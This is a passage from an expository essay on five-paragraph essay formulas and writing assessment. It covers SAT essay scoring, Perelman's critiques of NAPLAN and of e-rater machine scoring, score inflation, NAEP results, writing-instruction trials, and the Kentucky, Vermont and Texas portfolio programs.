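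The share depends on what the coders counted. *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, a College Board study by Kobrin, Deng and Shaw, found that 642 of 2,820 essays from the first three sittings of the test, or 23 percent, had five paragraphs. If the two samples are similar, only about one five-paragraph essay in three counted as typical. The others might have told a single story in five parts or discussed two examples at length. A four-paragraph essay with a thesis, two reasons and a conclusion is arguably just as formulaic. The average essay had 3.7 paragraphs, and some students who had practiced the full outline may have run out of time for the third reason.

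We also can't work out how the typical essays scored from the average for all five-paragraph essays, which was 7.7 out of 12. Suppose a third of them followed the formula. If those averaged 7.0, the others must have averaged about 8.1, which would suggest that scorers disliked the formula. If those averaged 8.4, the others must have averaged about 7.4, which would suggest that scorers liked it. Kobrin and colleagues planned to compare the two groups in a second phase of their research.

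### Length

A five-paragraph essay is usually longer than a three-paragraph one. Scorers who like long essays could therefore seem to reward the formula even if they hardly notice the number of paragraphs.

Perelman made the best-known case that scorers favor long essays. At a conference in March 2005, he told a College Board panelist that longer SAT essays seemed to score higher regardless of content. The panelist said he was jumping to conclusions, so Perelman began counting words. Winerip reports that he eventually went through all 54 scored essays that the College Board had made public. The shortest had about 100 words and got a 1, and the longest had about 400 and got a 6. Perelman said that anyone who graded the essays by length without reading them would be right more than 90 percent of the time. When Winerip held up an essay too far away to read, Perelman correctly guessed its score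 from its shape.

Kobrin and colleagues found a weaker correlation between length and score, 0.62, in the essays that students wrote for the real test. Length therefore accounted for 39 percent of the variation in scores. They cite earlier studies of other essay tests whose correlations also averaged in the 0.60s. One SAT essay got 11 out of 12 with only 220 words.

The published samples probably exaggerate the effect, because a testing program picks samples to show clear differences between levels, while most real essays fall near the middle. College Board officials told Winerip that scorers also rewarded good short essays and that not publishing any had been a mistake. But 16 of the 54 samples were the ones used to train scorers. Someone who learns what a 6 looks like from examples that are all long may come to expect length, even if the rubric never mentions it.

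A correlation of 0.62 is still large, and people disagree about what it means. Kobrin and colleagues defend the test by arguing that a student needs some space to develop a position. Good writers also tend to write faster. Researchers at testing organizations nevertheless took the problem seriously. In *Wordiness*, a memorandum for the Educational Testing Service (ETS), Powers (2005) reviewed the evidence on length as a threat to the validity of essay tests and suggested ways to study it.

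Among SAT essays with the same number of words, those that reached the second page averaged 7.2, compared with 6.5 for those that did not. This difference is hard to explain by development, because large handwriting or wide spacing can push an essay onto a second page without improving the argument. It looks like what Messick calls irrelevant easiness, although mistakes in the word counts could account for some of it.

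The same study provides the best available test of whether paragraphs matter apart from words:

| Paragraphs | Average score out of 12 | Share of essays |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5.6 | 7% |
| Two | 5.9 | 7% |
| Three | 6.7 | 22% |
| Four | 7.5 | 38% |
| Five | 7.7 | 23% |
| Six or more | 7.2 | 3% |

The differences between these averages became very small when Kobrin and colleagues adjusted for the number of words. Five-paragraph essays still scored slightly higher than four-paragraph essays of the same length, but no higher than three-paragraph ones. If scorers had been looking for five paragraphs, the three-paragraph essays should have scored lower. But a teacher who saw only the unadjusted averages could reasonably tell students to write five paragraphs.

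Adjusting for length may hide part of the formula's effect, though. Suppose a student who usually writes 200 words learns the outline, sees three sections to fill, and writes 300. If the score goes up, the formula caused the gain, even if the scorer rewarded only the extra words. Comparing only 300-word essays would miss this benefit. So teachers may be right that the outline raises scores but wrong about why, and another method that got students to write more might raise scores as much.

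### Reasons, support and conclusions

The formula also tells students what to put in each paragraph, and scorers might reward those parts. In *Argumentation Features and Essay Quality*, Crossley, Tian and Wan (2022) looked for those parts in essays by 314 first-year students at an American university, who had 25 minutes to answer one of two old SAT prompts. Experienced college writing teachers scored the essays from 1 to 6 on the SAT rubric and also rated features such as topic sentences and organization. In the 298 essays that contained an argument, two other readers marked its parts using a simplified version of Toulmin's scheme. They counted reasons for the main position and support for those reasons, which could be an example or just a further idea.

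The average essay gave 1.8 reasons for its position, so many students did not write the three that the formula calls for. The number of reasons correlated only weakly with the overall score (0.11). The correlation was 0.19 for both the number of supporting ideas and examples and the presence of a conclusion that restated the claims.

The conclusion had a somewhat stronger correlation, 0.32, with a combined rating for argument strength and organization. Critics find the conclusion the most mechanical part of the formula because it repeats what the student has already said. But scorers may not have been rewarding the repetition. Students had only 25 minutes to write, and those who finished a conclusion were probably the ones who planned well or wrote quickly.

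Crossley and colleagues then tried to predict the overall scores with random forests, a method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The numbers of reasons and supporting points explained 7.3 percent of the variation. They argue that, in most cases, the links between the parts of an argument matter more than the number of parts. For the overall scores, however, replacing these counts with counts of links raised the figure only to 7.5 percent, a difference that could easily be chance.

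These results don't support the idea that scorers check off three reasons and a conclusion, but they also offer little encouragement to people who want scorers to reward argument. The essays contained fewer than 20 counterclaims in total, so we can learn little from the study about how scorers treat students who answer objections, as students using Graff and Birkenstein's patterns would.

*Linguistic Features of Writing Quality*, another study that used automatic measures of language, found that the best predictors of essay ratings were sentence complexity, vocabulary variety and how common the words were. It also tested 26 measures of cohesion, which is how explicitly a text connects its ideas, for example by repeating nouns or using connecting words. None of these was related to the ratings, which makes it doubtful that approved transition words raise scores much by themselves. In the state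 essays that Swain and colleagues studied, transitions stood out more often at higher scores, but they dropped out of the regression, as voice did.

All of this research compares essays by different students, so it can't show whether a student would score differently by writing the same ideas in another form. Kobrin and colleagues suggested an experiment on length in which scorers would mark long and short essays on one topic that use the same examples. Researchers could test the formula in a similar way by taking an essay that reaches its position at the end and writing a second version of the same length, with the thesis first and three labeled reasons. Each scorer would see only one version.

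If the formulaic versions averaged 7.8 and the originals 7.2, the form would be worth 0.6 points, though people could still disagree about whether the formulaic versions were simply better writing. If the two versions scored the same, there would be much less to disagree about.

### Points for spelling and points for ideas

The SAT and the state test in Swain's study both used a single overall score, so readers could decide for themselves how much organization was worth. Analytic scoring fixes the weight of each criterion in advance. Australia's national literacy and numeracy test, NAPLAN, has a writing task scored this way. Perelman criticized it in a 2018 report commissioned by a teachers' union, the New South Wales Teachers Federation. In a passage quoted in School News, he objected that a piece of writing could earn at most five marks for ideas but up to six for spelling, even though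 the point of writing is to communicate ideas.

Suppose two students get the same marks on every criterion except ideas and spelling. One makes a thoughtful argument in plain words and gets 5 for ideas and 3 for spelling. The other has little to say but has memorized some difficult words, and gets 2 for ideas and 6 for spelling. Both get 8 marks in total for the two criteria. A holistic scorer could decide that the first student was the better writer, but a marker who only adds up the points has to give them the same score.

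Perelman also published advice for getting a top score, which the union reprinted in NSW Teachers Federation's *NAPLAN fosters bad writing* (2018). Among other things, he told students to:

- memorize words from the test's list of difficult and challenging spellings and use them throughout, without worrying much about their meaning;
- avoid any word they can't spell;
- repeat the language and ideas of the prompt;
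- start at least one sentence with "although";
- write at least four paragraphs and preferably five, with at least four sentences in every paragraph except the last, and not worry about repeating ideas.

His sample sentence for the fourth item was "Although these instructions are stupid, they will produce a high mark". He meant the advice as criticism. He told the NSW Teachers Federation that if students followed it and scored well, their results would show which parts of writing the test measured and which it did not.

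This is a good test of a scoring system, but the advice is only a prediction until students try it. They would need to write one essay with the instructions and one without, and the markers shouldn't know which is which. Memorizing hard words should help if the marks for spelling depend on them. Repeating ideas looks riskier because it was associated with low scores in Swain's study, although an Australian student who lost marks for ideas could still get all six marks for spelling.

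The Australian Curriculum, Assessment and Reporting Authority, which runs the test, replied that Perelman had wrongly compared it with tests that serve other purposes. According to Education Career's *NAPLAN writing criticised*, the authority said its marking guide concentrates on the fundamentals of effective writing, spelling and grammar. This is a reasonable defense of giving spelling six marks if people treat the result mostly as a measure of spelling and grammar. It is a weaker defense of a score that parents and schools take to mean how well a child writes. It also doesn't justify rewarding memorized words, because a student who has learned 20 hard words for the test has not necessarily become a better speller.

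### When a machine scores the essay

The union first contacted Perelman because the authority and the federal education minister wanted computers to mark the Australian essays instead of people (Perelman, in *Reports and media coverage*). He had already spent several years attacking computer scoring in the United States.

The program Perelman studied most was e-rater, from ETS. Its developers searched large numbers of human-scored essays for measurable features that went with high scores. The program then added up these features, weighted to match the human scores as closely as possible. For example, it judged vocabulary by the length and rarity of the words. For organization and development, it counted the parts of the essay and measured their average length, according to Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*. The classroom version flagged any paragraph with fewer than four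 sentences, which is also the minimum in Perelman's advice to Australian students.

Perelman compares these features to a wall of books in someone's house. The owner has probably read a lot, but decorators also buy books by the foot. In 2014 he and three undergraduates from MIT and Harvard built a program that took up to three keywords and produced pages of grammatical-looking nonsense, such as "Society will always authenticate curriculum; some for assassinations and others to a concession."

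Perelman submitted 38 of these essays to a practice website for the Graduate Record Examination, a graduate school admissions test. E-rater gave all of them at least 4 out of 6. Sixteen got a 6, and 14 of those had between 950 and 999 words, just under the site's limit of 1,000. By contrast, early scoring programs gave the Gettysburg Address, which has 271 words, only 2s and 3s.

So a meaningless essay could get the top score from e-rater. The experiment doesn't show how much of the score came from having enough paragraphs, because the essay was also very long and full of rare words. ETS researchers tested vocabulary separately in 2014 and found only a modest gain from replacing ordinary words with longer, rarer ones. Perelman answers that they replaced only 5 percent of the words, or ten in a 200-word essay.

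ETS later developed a filter to catch essays from Perelman's program. A newer version of e-rater still gave the program's nonsense essays 3s and 4s on tasks like those in the practice test, and mostly 5s on a task that Perelman thinks came from a test for teachers. He considers the filter irrelevant because nobody could run his program in an exam room. But a student could memorize long words and padded phrases, which the filter would probably miss.

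Bridgeman (2012), an ETS researcher, wrote that research had shown a common criticism of machine scoring to be false. Critics had argued that because a machine can't assess the quality of thinking, it can never predict how a student will do on a later essay test as well as a human reader can. Bridgeman and Perelman could both be right. Among students who write as they normally would, those with large vocabularies often argue well too, so a program that measures vocabulary can make good predictions. The predictions become less reliable when students learn rare words to raise their scores.

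Some students have long prepared by memorizing shell language, wording general enough to fit almost any prompt, and filling in the subject on the day. On one of the graduate test's essays, e-rater gave test takers from mainland China scores more than half a point higher on average than human readers did. In a passage that Perelman quotes, Bridgeman and two colleagues suggest a possible reason, which is that coaching schools there had students memorize large chunks of text. Human readers might give such an essay a fairly low score if they recognized the text as somewhat off topic, while e-rater would give it a high score for its grammar and structure. The researchers did not test this explanation by comparing coached students with uncoached ones.

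Human readers have to recognize memorized writing before they can mark it down. Perelman retells an account from Brooklyn College, where readers of placement essays found a batch of papers that all connected their paragraphs with "however," "accordingly" and "therefore," in that order. The coaching was obvious because the papers were together. A reader who saw just one of them, for three minutes, among essays from other schools, might have thought it was well organized.

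## Does writing learned for the test carry over to other writing?

The Brooklyn College applicants who joined their paragraphs with "however," "accordingly" and "therefore" may well have raised their placement scores, but higher scores wouldn't show whether they could write a better lab report. Critics of the tests doubt that they could. Defenders who call the formula a scaffold are right only if at least some of the learning carries over.

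### Where a higher score comes from

Daniel Koretz, a testing researcher at Harvard, studies what happens to scores when schools are under pressure to raise them. He uses "score inflation" for a rise in scores without a matching rise in the ability they are supposed to measure. In *Measuring Up*, Koretz (2008) gives the example of a magazine that tests applicants on 40 words to find out who has a large vocabulary. If someone teaches every applicant those 40 words just before the test, nearly everyone will do well, and the editor will learn very little about their vocabularies, even though the words were well chosen.

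Koretz (2015) lists seven kinds of test preparation in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*. Teaching more effectively, teaching for longer and working harder lead to real learning if schools don't overdo them, while cheating leads to none. Reallocation, which means moving time and effort toward what the test covers, may or may not lead to real learning. Koretz considers alignment, which means matching lessons to the official standards and the test, to be reallocation too. The last kind is coaching, in which teachers concentrate on small details of the test that usually have little to do with the subject. Koretz includes details of scoring rubrics among these.

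A teacher preparing students for an essay test might produce real learning by having them ask whether each fact supports the reason it follows, which would also help them in a history paper. A teacher who replaces the research paper with three more persuasive essays is reallocating class time. The students will probably argue better, but they will know less about research than last year's class did. Having students memorize an opening that fits any prompt is coaching, and their scores will overstate how well they write, even in persuasive essays.

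Koretz describes the difference between a test and an ability in terms of weights. Each part of the ability has some importance to the people who use the scores, and some influence on the score, and the two may not match. Suppose that people who see a writing score care equally about three skills, but the test covers only one of them and also rewards a memorized opening:

| | Weight in the score | Weight in the ability | Change after a year of test preparation |
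|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing from general knowledge | 80% | One third | +10 points |
| Arguing from sources | 0 | One third | −6 points |
| Revising | 0 | One third | −4 points |
| Opening that restates the prompt | 20% | 0 | +15 points |

In this invented case, the score rises by 11 points, while the average of the three skills doesn't change. Eight of those points reflect a real improvement in arguing from general knowledge, and the other three come from the opening.

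The five-paragraph outline is hard to place in this scheme because people disagree about whether it counts as good organization. Those who think it does will call teaching it reallocation at worst, while the others will call it coaching. They could settle part of the argument by giving students a task that the outline does not suit. In an interview with Education Week, Koretz endorsed a remark by Audrey Qualls that students have made real gains only if they can cope with "unfamiliar particulars". He pointed out that employers and professors will not rewrite their problems to look like the state test.

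### State gains and an outside test

Researchers usually look for inflation by comparing scores on a state's test with scores on a test that schools have less reason to prepare for, most often the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to samples of students. The best-known comparisons are in reading and mathematics. They report gains as effect sizes, meaning the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely students' scores are spread.

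In the early 1990s, Kentucky began rewarding and penalizing schools for their scores on state tests. Its legislature required these tests to reflect the NAEP specifications, so gains on one should have shown up on the other. After two years, fourth-grade reading scores had risen by about 0.75 standard deviations on the state test and not at all on NAEP. After three years, gains in fourth- and eighth-grade mathematics were about four times as large on the state test as on NAEP. The state tests relied mainly on written answers and performance tasks, so replacing multiple-choice questions evidently does not prevent score inflation.

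*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared Texas fourth graders' reading scores in 1994 and 1998. Scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the racial or ethnic group, but scores on NAEP, a separate national test, rose by only 0.13 to 0.15. So about a third to two fifths of the gain also appeared on NAEP. In fourth-grade mathematics, NAEP gains were larger, at 0.25 to 0.43, and well above the national trend, but gains on the state test were again much larger. Texas students probably did improve in mathematics, but by less than the state scores suggested.

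The gap between Black and white students narrowed substantially on the state test but grew slightly on NAEP, and by 1998 it was about half as large on the state test. Klein and colleagues suggest that schools with many poor and minority students may have spent more time on test preparation. They also suggest that the state test was too easy to show how far ahead some students were. If preparation was the reason, a state could believe it was helping its disadvantaged students while they remained at least as far behind in reading. People who defend formulas because they help disadvantaged students would need to rule out the same problem in writing.

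Klein and colleagues also gave other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools. Students who did well on the state mathematics test tended to do well on a different mathematics test, with a correlation of 0.46. But the correlation between school averages on the two tests was only 0.02, so a school's state test results were almost useless for predicting its results on the other test. The schools came from one part of Texas and were not a representative sample, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to draw conclusions from them.

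A gap between two tests doesn't prove that scores are inflated. The testing specialist Robert Linn, whom Klein and colleagues quote, cautioned that it doesn't prove NAEP right and the state wrong. The tests may cover different things, and students may not try as hard on NAEP, although this would matter less when comparing gains if their effort stayed about the same each year. Phelps also disputes the usual explanation of inflation. He argues that the American scandal of the 1980s, when states across the country claimed above-average scores, involved tests with no stakes, and that the doctor who uncovered it blamed cheating and lax security.

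Low stakes are a weak objection to Koretz's account, though. The first study to measure score inflation took place in a district where teachers felt strong pressure but faced none of the formal penalties that came later. Four years after the district changed its test, third graders' mathematics scores were inflated by half a school year. Illinois teachers who taught a formula for a low-stakes test may have been responding to similar pressure. Cheating is a more serious alternative explanation, because researchers can't distinguish it from coaching by comparing averages.

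These results suggest that essay test scores are probably inflated, but they don't measure the inflation. Koretz thinks scores are easiest to inflate when a test covers a small part of the subject and covers the same part every year. A state test that asks for one persuasive essay a year meets both conditions. The topic changes, but teachers can predict the kind of essay, the time limit and the rubric.

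### National writing scores

Nobody could have made the Texas comparison for writing in 2000, because NAEP had introduced its writing test in that form only in 1998 and there was no trend to compare with the state's essay scores. NAEP repeated the test in 2002 and 2007. *More Students Master 'Basics' on Writing NAEP* (Manzo, 2008) reports that eighth graders gained six points on a 300-point scale between 1998 and 2007, and 12th graders gained five between 2002 and 2007. The weakest tenth of the 12th graders gained 11. Of the 38 states and other jurisdictions with eighth-grade scores for both 2002 and 2007, 20 improved and one, North Carolina, declined slightly.

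This weighs against the view that the state tests were making students worse at writing in general. The weakest seniors also gained a lot, as one would expect if a simple structure mainly helps people who can't yet organize an essay. But the averages don't show what those students had learned in class, or whether states with bare prompts did worse than the others. Manzo reports that, of four big-city districts with comparable scores, only Houston did not improve. The Texas test may not be to blame, because Chicago improved and Hillocks found even more teachers using a formula in Illinois than in Texas.

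NAEP was also a fairly easy test of whether writing skills carry over. Each student got two of 17 tasks, which called for stories, explanations or arguments. The tasks were more varied than those on most state tests, but students still had to write on demand about a subject they had just seen. The outline could help with at least some of these tasks. A gain on NAEP therefore shows little about whether a student can revise a long paper or write up an experiment.

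The latest published results come from 2011, when students took a new version on computers. Only 24 percent of eighth and 12th graders reached the proficient level. *A Brief History of Accountability and Standardized Testing* cites this as a sign that years of required testing had not improved writing. The figure for eighth graders had been 33 percent in 2007, but the new test was designed differently, so the drop doesn't show that students' writing got worse. The federal law behind the required testing also didn't cover writing.

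A newer figure may not be available for many years. The National Assessment Governing Board, which oversees NAEP, had planned a national writing test for grades 4, 8 and 12 in 2032 but cut it in May 2025, according to K-12 Dive (2026). A year later the board restored some of the other tests it had cut. Its *NAEP Assessment Schedule* (2026) for 2028 to 2036 includes reading, mathematics, science, civics and history, but not writing.

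### Trials of structure and strategies

Controlled trials provide better evidence for the defenders than any of these averages, because they compare students who had a certain kind of lesson with similar students who did not. In *A Meta-Analysis of Writing Instruction for Adolescent Students*, Graham and Perin (2007) combined experiments and quasi-experiments with students in grades 4 to 12. These are some of the average effects on the quality of students' writing:

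| Kind of teaching | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Strategies for planning, revising and editing | 0.82 |
| Specific goals for the finished piece | 0.70 |
| A process approach, with drafting, revision and real readers | 0.32 |
| Study of good models | 0.25 |
| Grammar lessons | −0.32 |

An effect of 0.82 would move an average student to about the 79th percentile of the comparison group. A 2023 meta-analysis by Graham and nine colleagues, covering grades 6 to 12, again found that strategy instruction improved writing. *A Meta-Analysis of Writing Instruction for Students in the Elementary Grades* (Graham, McKeown and colleagues, 2012) found an effect of 0.59 for teaching text structure, such as the parts of a story or a persuasive essay.

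Studies of specific goals show that telling students what a piece should contain can improve it, despite Kohn's fears about handing out criteria. A teacher might ask for a persuasive letter that states a belief, supports it with two or three reasons and examples, and explains why some readers might disagree and why they are mistaken. The belief and reasons could describe a five-paragraph essay, but the teacher also asks for objections, which such an essay usually leaves out. Students in these studies typically have the goals in front of them while they write the piece that researchers score, so it's less clear how they would write a month later without the list.

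None of these categories is the five-paragraph essay. Strategy lessons teach students how to plan and check their work, and in good ones students gradually learn to do this on their own. Schaffer's course sets how many sentences of each type students should write. The trials support teaching structure explicitly, especially to young children, but the 0.82 is not an estimate of the effect of drilling an outline.

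Many trials also scored the same kind of writing that the lessons had covered. If students learn to plan persuasive essays and then write better ones than the comparison group, they have learned something, but perhaps nothing they could use in other kinds of writing. Hillocks's large gain at Maine West has the same limitation.

In *Improving the Writing, Knowledge, and Motivation of Struggling Young Writers*, Harris, Graham and Mason (2006) taught second graders in city schools, many from low-income families, to plan stories and persuasive essays. For the essays, the children learned to say what they believed, give three or more reasons, and wrap up, which is close to the formula. They did better than children in a writing workshop on both kinds of writing, and also on personal narratives and informative pieces, which the lessons had not covered. In one version of the program, pairs of children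 talked about where else they could use what they had learned and helped each other do so. This further improved some aspects of their writing, including in the kinds they had not been taught.

This is probably the most encouraging result for the scaffold argument, since weak writers learned something like a formula and wrote better when the task changed. But the children also learned to set goals and monitor their own work, so the list of parts may not account for most of the improvement. A second grader's informative piece may also be only a few sentences long, and stating a topic, adding several points and writing an ending suits that task quite well. The experiment can't show whether a 12th grader who has written outlines for six years can organize a paper whose argument changes halfway through.

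### From school to college

O'Neill and colleagues cite research showing that college writing assignments vary by discipline and between undergraduate and graduate courses, while many placement tests ask for only one kind of writing. A sociology professor might hand out two studies of teenagers with part-time jobs, only one of which found that working lowered grades, and ask why they disagree. A student could begin, "The studies disagree for three reasons," and this would be fine if there were three. But if the whole difference came from how many hours the teenagers worked, the student would need to spend most of the paragraph on that one point, and might have to work it out while writing.

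Mike Rose's student Laurel padded a paper because she believed every essay needed three points. Her case is direct evidence that a rule learned in school can hinder a writer, but it is a single case, and she had also heard the rule in college.

DeMartino, who works on teacher training at the University of Pittsburgh's Institute for Learning, followed a group of students at an urban high school from the start of ninth grade to graduation. Their teachers' rubrics and prompts asked for the same structure in every assignment, every year: an introduction, three pieces of evidence or three body paragraphs, and a conclusion. By the end of 12th grade, the students were good at the formula and convinced that it would serve them well in college. One said that an essay should have five paragraphs and "that is good for school."

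The school in DeMartino's account kept students for four years on the form that Nunnally compares to training wheels. This is good evidence against assuming that teachers will remove a scaffold when students no longer need it. Along with the form, the students learned a belief about essays that may be harder to correct than a missing skill. But the account ends at graduation, so it contains no college papers or grades.

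DeMartino cites other writers who report that the form often frustrates professors, who think it prevents extended thinking. That is an opinion, and Kerri Smith held the opposite one. Both could be right if Smith was comparing students who knew the form with students who could barely organize a page, while the frustrated professors were comparing students who knew it with the writers they hoped to teach. DeMartino adds that students often need remedial writing courses in college. But students take those courses for many reasons, and without a comparison group nobody can say how many would have avoided them if their high schools had taught other forms.

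A useful study would follow students with similar ninth-grade writing from schools that taught one form and schools that taught several. Researchers would collect the students' papers from first-year courses in different subjects, and readers who didn't know which school each student came from would judge how well each paper met its assignment. If students from the one-form schools wrote five-paragraph essays only when the form suited the assignment, the critics' case would be much weaker. The professors' frustration would seem more justified if those students used the same form for both sociology and biology.

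DeMartino would keep test writing but confine it to a few weeks before the exam. Students would compare strong and weak samples before they see the rubric. They would also discuss who reads such essays and when the form is useful, a question Schaffer's course mostly leaves out. Koretz might count some of this as coaching, but he accepts a little coaching when a test's format is unfamiliar. DeMartino gives no results for the plan, and a school would still have to teach other kinds of writing during the rest of the year.

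## Can a different kind of assessment prevent the narrowing?

DeMartino's plan leaves the state test as it is. Kentucky, Vermont and Texas each tried scoring work that students had written over the school year. New York kept the timed essay but gave students material to write about.

### Kentucky's portfolios

Kentucky began collecting portfolios from every fourth, eighth and twelfth grader in fall 1991, as part of a law that rebuilt the state's school system. Officials expected teachers to teach to whatever the state scored, so they required the kinds of writing they wanted taught. Callahan, in *Kentucky's State-Mandated Writing Portfolios and Teacher Accountability*, lists what a senior had to submit in 1992–93:

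- a table of contents
- a personal narrative
- a short piece of fiction
- three pieces with purposes such as predicting an outcome, defending a position or solving a problem
- a letter to the reviewer about the pieces and how the student wrote them

Two of the pieces had to come from classes other than English. The list of required pieces alone probably did a lot to keep the five-paragraph essay from taking over, because an outline with three reasons doesn't help students write a short story.

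Teachers at the student's own school rated the whole portfolio as Novice, Apprentice, Proficient or Distinguished. The scoring guide put purpose and audience first and surface features such as spelling last. The state calculated an index for each school, one sixth of which came from portfolio scores, and set a target for the school to reach within two years. Schools that improved could earn money. If a school's scores fell, the state could declare it "a school in crisis" and retrain, transfer or fire its teachers. Seniors had to submit a portfolio to graduate, but they could graduate with a low score.

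### A year at Pine View

Callahan spent 1992–93 with the nine English teachers at Pine View, a pseudonym for a Kentucky high school. Most seniors said the portfolios had led to more writing in their classes, and many in the lower-track courses were very proud of their collections. Before portfolios were required, a student could graduate having written no more than an occasional paragraph.

To make room for this, one teacher gave up a popular course comparing Greek mythology with Hebrew Scripture, and another gave up a class on regional writers. Teachers also dropped writing assignments that had worked well but didn't produce suitable pieces for the portfolio. This is construct narrowing, even though Kentucky's assessment covered far more kinds of writing than a timed essay does.

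Students found ways around the requirements too. Some reworked English assignments to look like work from another class, and one persuaded a science teacher to excuse him from a paper because he "already had enough" for his portfolio. The English teachers suspected that some of the work was not authentic but seldom investigated. One teacher said, "We are being graded, not the students." An incomplete portfolio automatically got the lowest rating, which would have hurt the school's score.

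Callahan (1997), in *Tests Worth Taking*, concludes that the portfolios changed how much students wrote, what kinds of writing they did and the criteria for judging it, but did not demonstrably change how teachers taught writing. Only three of the nine teachers had any training in teaching writing. For most of the department, the "writing process" meant making students revise a paper at least once. However, this was one school in the second year of a rushed program, and the state had changed the required contents and the scoring scale over the summer. By 2001, most of the Kentucky teachers whom O'Neill's team surveyed had attended training in the past year, so later classrooms may have been quite different.

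Wolf and McIver (1998), in *Writing Whirligigs*, describe a more hopeful case. Mr. Bass, a pseudonym for a seventh-grade teacher in eastern Kentucky, said the reform had moved him toward a workshop style of teaching. He read literature with his students, discussed problems in his own poems and met with students about their drafts. But he also had to prepare them for two other state writing tasks, including a 90-minute essay. He had students draft every possible kind of portfolio piece by Christmas and avoided spending three days revising something a student might never submit. He felt the testing kept him from fully using the approach the reform had taught him.

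One of Mr. Bass's students was stuck on a piece about his grandfather. Mr. Bass drew him a triple-decker cheeseburger, with the grandfather's influence as the bun and fishing, hunting and the woods as the filling. The drawing got the boy writing again, and Wolf and McIver admired it. It closely resembles a five-paragraph outline, but Mr. Bass offered it to one student who needed it, for a subject the student cared about.

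Portfolios can also produce formulaic writing. *Creating the Subject of Portfolios* (2004), a study of Kentucky's required portfolios, found that students' reflective letters had become a set genre. Students adopted its tone and content because they were confident that state evaluators would approve, and the letters tended to tell stylized stories of progress. The state's handbook suggested that students write about their goals, their "progress and growth" and the people who had influenced them, so a student who thought the year had been a waste of time would have had little reason to say so.

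### Teachers scoring their own schools

At Pine View, each teacher spent about 13 minutes on a portfolio, or roughly two minutes per piece. The readers worked for the school whose score was at stake, and auditors regularly thought they had been too generous.

According to FairTest's *Kentucky Portfolio Scoring Improves*, an audit in 1992–93 lowered school scores by an average of more than 35 points on a 140-point scale. A later audit covered 6,592 portfolios from 100 schools. In schools chosen at random, the auditors agreed with the original rating 76.8 percent of the time and lowered the school's score by about five points. In schools chosen because their scores looked suspicious, they agreed 73.1 percent of the time and lowered the score by about 11 points. FairTest sees this as evidence that teachers score more accurately with experience.

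The improvement did not satisfy critics. Education Week reports that in 1995 a review panel had called the scoring too subjective and inconsistent and recommended leaving portfolios out of the test results, but the state refused. KSN&C's *audit shows cats assessment challenges* (2008) reports that a critic named Cothran said an audit of the 2005–06 portfolios showed that about 75 percent of those rated Distinguished had been graded too high. Some of this would happen even with unbiased teachers, because when scoring is imprecise, the top group includes many portfolios that happened to get a generous reader, and a second reader will tend to mark those lower. But that can't explain why average scores fell in schools chosen at random.

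The state also limited how much teachers could help, to keep them from inflating scores by improving the work themselves. The Bluegrass Institute, an advocacy group critical of the program, argues that these rules got in the way of teaching writing. That seems plausible. Suggesting a better opening may be good teaching, but it makes the portfolio weaker evidence of what the student can do alone.

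In 2009 the legislature ended the scoring of portfolios for accountability. Lawmakers were responding to complaints from educators and parents that the portfolios took too much time from instruction (Hoff, *Kentucky Tests Tied to Tougher Standards*, 2009). The new system was to use on-demand essays and a separate test of editing and mechanics (Kentucky Legislature, *09RS SB1*, 2009). Schools still had to keep portfolios, which under the law were to represent "the interests and growth of the student over time" (*Arts, practical, portfolio transition*, 2009).

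Rich Crowe, the superintendent in Frankfort, saw no reason to "waste our time" on portfolios that nobody scored and that didn't count. Fayette County decided to keep scoring them (*Figuring Out What Gets Tested* (2009)). Robert Sexton, who led a citizens' group that supported the state's school reforms, told Louisville Public Media (2009) that losing the portfolios was very unfortunate. Crowe's reaction suggests that in some districts the use of portfolios depended on the scoring. If Hillocks is right about test form, formulas should have become more common in Kentucky after 2009. Comparing teachers' assignments from before and after the change would be a good test of that.

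### Low agreement in Vermont

Vermont started its statewide portfolios in the same year as Kentucky, with much lower stakes. A fourth grader's writing portfolio contained the student's best piece, a letter explaining the choice, a poem, story or personal narration, a response to something such as a book or event, and a prose piece from another subject. Eighth graders had to include three prose pieces. Raters gave one set of scores to the best piece and another to the rest, using a scale of 1 to 4 for each of five criteria: purpose, organization, details, voice and tone, and usage and grammar.

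Koretz, Stecher and colleagues (1994), in *The Evolution of a Portfolio Program*, compared the scores that two raters gave the same portfolio. These are the correlations between their total scores:

| | 1991–92 | 1992–93 |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 4 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Grade 8 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The totals combine all ten ratings, which evens out some of the disagreement. For one criterion on the best piece, the average correlations between raters were only 0.35 to 0.45. In Diederich's 1961 study, where readers had no common criteria, the correlation was 0.31.

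Koretz, Stecher and colleagues (1993) explain in *Can Portfolios Assess Student Performance and Influence Instruction?* that Vermont withheld many of its first-year results, including school averages, because the scores were unreliable. Averages for small schools were also unreliable because a few unusual students could change them a lot. Education Week reported in 1995 that, after seven years of development, the writing scores had only recently become reliable enough to report below the state level.

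More training might have helped, but the raters also seem to have wanted different things. When they rescored a few portfolios two days later, their new totals correlated with their own earlier ones at 0.83 in grade 4 and 0.77 in grade 8. They may have remembered some scores, but if not, each rater had fairly stable opinions that differed from the other raters', as Broad would expect.

Freedom of choice made it harder for raters to agree. One portfolio might have a poem about a dog and a response to a math problem, and the next a short story and a response to an election, but the same five criteria had to fit all of them. Koretz and colleagues note that another portfolio assessment had achieved high agreement by using a separate rubric for each genre. This might have worked in Vermont, but a rubric for stories would also have given teachers a more exact description of what a story should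 contain, and they could have taught children to write to it.

### The Texas Writing Pilot

Texas faced the same problem on a larger scale. Under a 2015 law, the state tried an alternative to its regular writing test in grades 4 and 7 and in the first two high school English courses. Texas Education Agency's *Texas Writing Pilot Program* (2018) describes what went into each student's portfolio:

1. The student wrote a timed piece in the fall, choosing from three prompts, with a limit of 35 to 60 minutes depending on grade.
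2. During the year, the student planned, drafted and revised two pieces in different genres.
3. In the spring, the student wrote a second timed piece under the same conditions as the first, so that teachers could look for improvement.

The student's teacher scored the work, another educator scored it without seeing the first score, and experienced raters scored a sample.

The pilot involved 1,707 students in its first year, and it could exempt schools from the regular writing test. Enrollment for the second year rose to over 50,000, then fell to about 30,000 after the state clarified that certain schools, including those rated as needing improvement, would still have to give the test. Some schools had probably joined to avoid it.

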